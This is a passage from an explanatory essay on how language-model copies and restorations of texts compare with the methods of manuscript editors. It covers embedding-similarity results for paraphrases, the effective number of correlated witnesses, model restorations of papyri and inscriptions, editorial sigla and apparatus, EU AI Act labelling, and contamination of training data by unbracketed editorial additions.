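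The researchers converted every text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They took the median of the copies' embeddings and scored its similarity to the original's embedding, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Compared with the original | Paraphrased | Paraphrased with a slant |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the copies | 0.961 | 0.980 |
| Llama 3 | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
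| GPT-4o mini | 0.899 | 0.963 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.895 | 0.981 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.847 | 0.938 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.845 | 0.870 |

The median was closer to the original than most of the models' copies. Llama 3 did about as well as the median in the first test, and Phi-4 mini did so in the second. Aguilar-Canto and colleagues see this as support for Bédier's practice of editing from one good copy. But the most faithful model in the second test ranked only fourth in the first, and an editor without the original couldn't have known which copy to trust.

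The median is also a list of numbers, not a text, so this experiment recovered the original's approximate content but not its wording. The slants were easy to average out because three models leaned one way and three the other. If all six had leaned the same way, the median would have too.

To recover the original wording, an editor must compare the copies place by place. If six copies of a six-sentence text each lack a different sentence, every sentence survives in five copies, and the editor can restore the whole text. If all six lack the same sentence, the editor cannot tell from the copies that it ever existed.

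### How much a hundred copies are worth

Averaging or voting works only to the extent that the copies' errors are independent. Statisticians express this with a formula for the *effective number* of witnesses:

**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

Here n is the number of copies, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The formula assumes that all the copies are equally accurate and equally correlated.

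The effective number of copies is the number of independent copies whose average would have the same error variance as the average of the actual copies. If each copy's error has a variance of 1, the average of n independent copies has a variance of 1/n. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, because the errors that the copies share don't cancel out.

With 100 copies and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3. The table gives other cases.

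| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 copies to 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than a tenth of an independent witness. A single copy with unrelated errors would add a whole one, if the editor weighted it properly. For the same reason, manuscript editors count all the copies from one lost exemplar as a single line of descent.

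Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for models that rewrite the same text, but it is unlikely to be near zero. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and most of the models in the paraphrase experiments tended to make claims sound more certain. Someone trying to recover a lost text would therefore do better with a few copies made by different models, or by a person, than with a hundred made by one model.

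The same principle applies to guesses about missing words. In Battezzato, Graziosi and Haubold (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Greek Philology*, Graziosi cites the Italian philologist Sebastiano Timpanaro's view that a conjecture is most trustworthy when different editors arrive at it independently. Two language models that propose the same word may not have done so independently, because both may have learned it from the same printed edition.

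### Fluent restorations can be wrong

Models are now good at filling gaps in damaged texts. In *Instruction-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Text Restoration of Ancient Greek Papyri*, Cullhed (2024) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to restore up to ten missing letters, and tested it by hiding letters that survive. The model's first suggestion was right for 73.5% of the gaps in papyri and 63.7% of those in inscriptions. In an earlier test by other researchers, human experts restored 25.3% of similar gaps in inscriptions, and the researchers' own model restored 61.8%.

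More than a quarter of the first suggestions are still wrong, and a wrong one can read as well as a right one. In one of Latin BERT's examples, two Carthaginians capture the consul Cornelius at Lipari in the "[blank] Punic War". The model's first choice was "second", which fits the grammar, but the editor had correctly supplied "first".

Historical evidence can't always show which reading is correct. The Coptic *Gospel of Philip* survives in only one manuscript, which has gaps. According to *Lacuna Language Learning* (2024), one version of a model preferred "cheek" for one of these gaps, and another preferred "forehead". Both words make sense, and there is no other copy to check them against.

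*Stoicheia* warns about such restorations: "The danger is not that it is wrong but that it is fluent." Other scholars may quote a plausible restoration as if it rested on evidence. Showing an expert several candidates is safer than printing the first. Graziosi reports that in tests on gaps in Greek texts, experts with access to a model's suggestions did better than either the experts or the model alone.

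### Marking what somebody changed

Editors have long used signs to distinguish surviving text from text they have supplied. In editions of papyri and inscriptions, square brackets enclose lost letters that the editor has restored, and a dot under a letter means it is hard to read. Angle brackets enclose words or letters that the editor thinks a copyist left out. Daggers around a passage mean that the editor considers it corrupt and can't repair it.

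Editors also list rejected readings in an *apparatus* at the foot of the page. In the chronicle about the monk Hugh, an editor who printed "Abbot" would add a note such as "Abbot C D : Prior A B". A reader who disagrees can then restore "Prior". This is a useful check because, as Battezzato notes in *The End of Philology*, editors often present their conjectures in the language of truth and certainty.

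Labels for model-written text are much cruder. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text to mark it in a way that software can recognise. It exempts systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the text. Publishers must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

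These labels show at most that a model was involved, but not which words it changed or what the text said before. The exemption for standard editing also covers many of the small changes that are hardest to notice, such as a modernised spelling or a missing "perhaps". Scientists often don't disclose that they used a model, according to surveys that Holzwarth and colleagues cite.

A saved draft with tracked changes would be a better counterpart to the apparatus, because it records every rejected reading. A reader can also use it to undo the changes, which is not possible with a label or detector. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities examine drafts and revision histories and not rely on a detector's score alone.

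Marks help only as long as later copies keep them. In "populus romanus <ter> cum carthaginiensibus dimicavit" ("the Roman people fought the Carthaginians three times"), the angle brackets show that an editor added "ter" ("three times"). The Latin BERT paper removed sentences with such additions from the model's training text so that it could test the model fairly. It also discarded test sentences whose restored wording appeared elsewhere in the training text, because other versions of a work may print an editor's addition without the brackets. A model trained on an unmarked version could later suggest "ter" for the gap, and a scholar might take this as independent support for the editor's guess.
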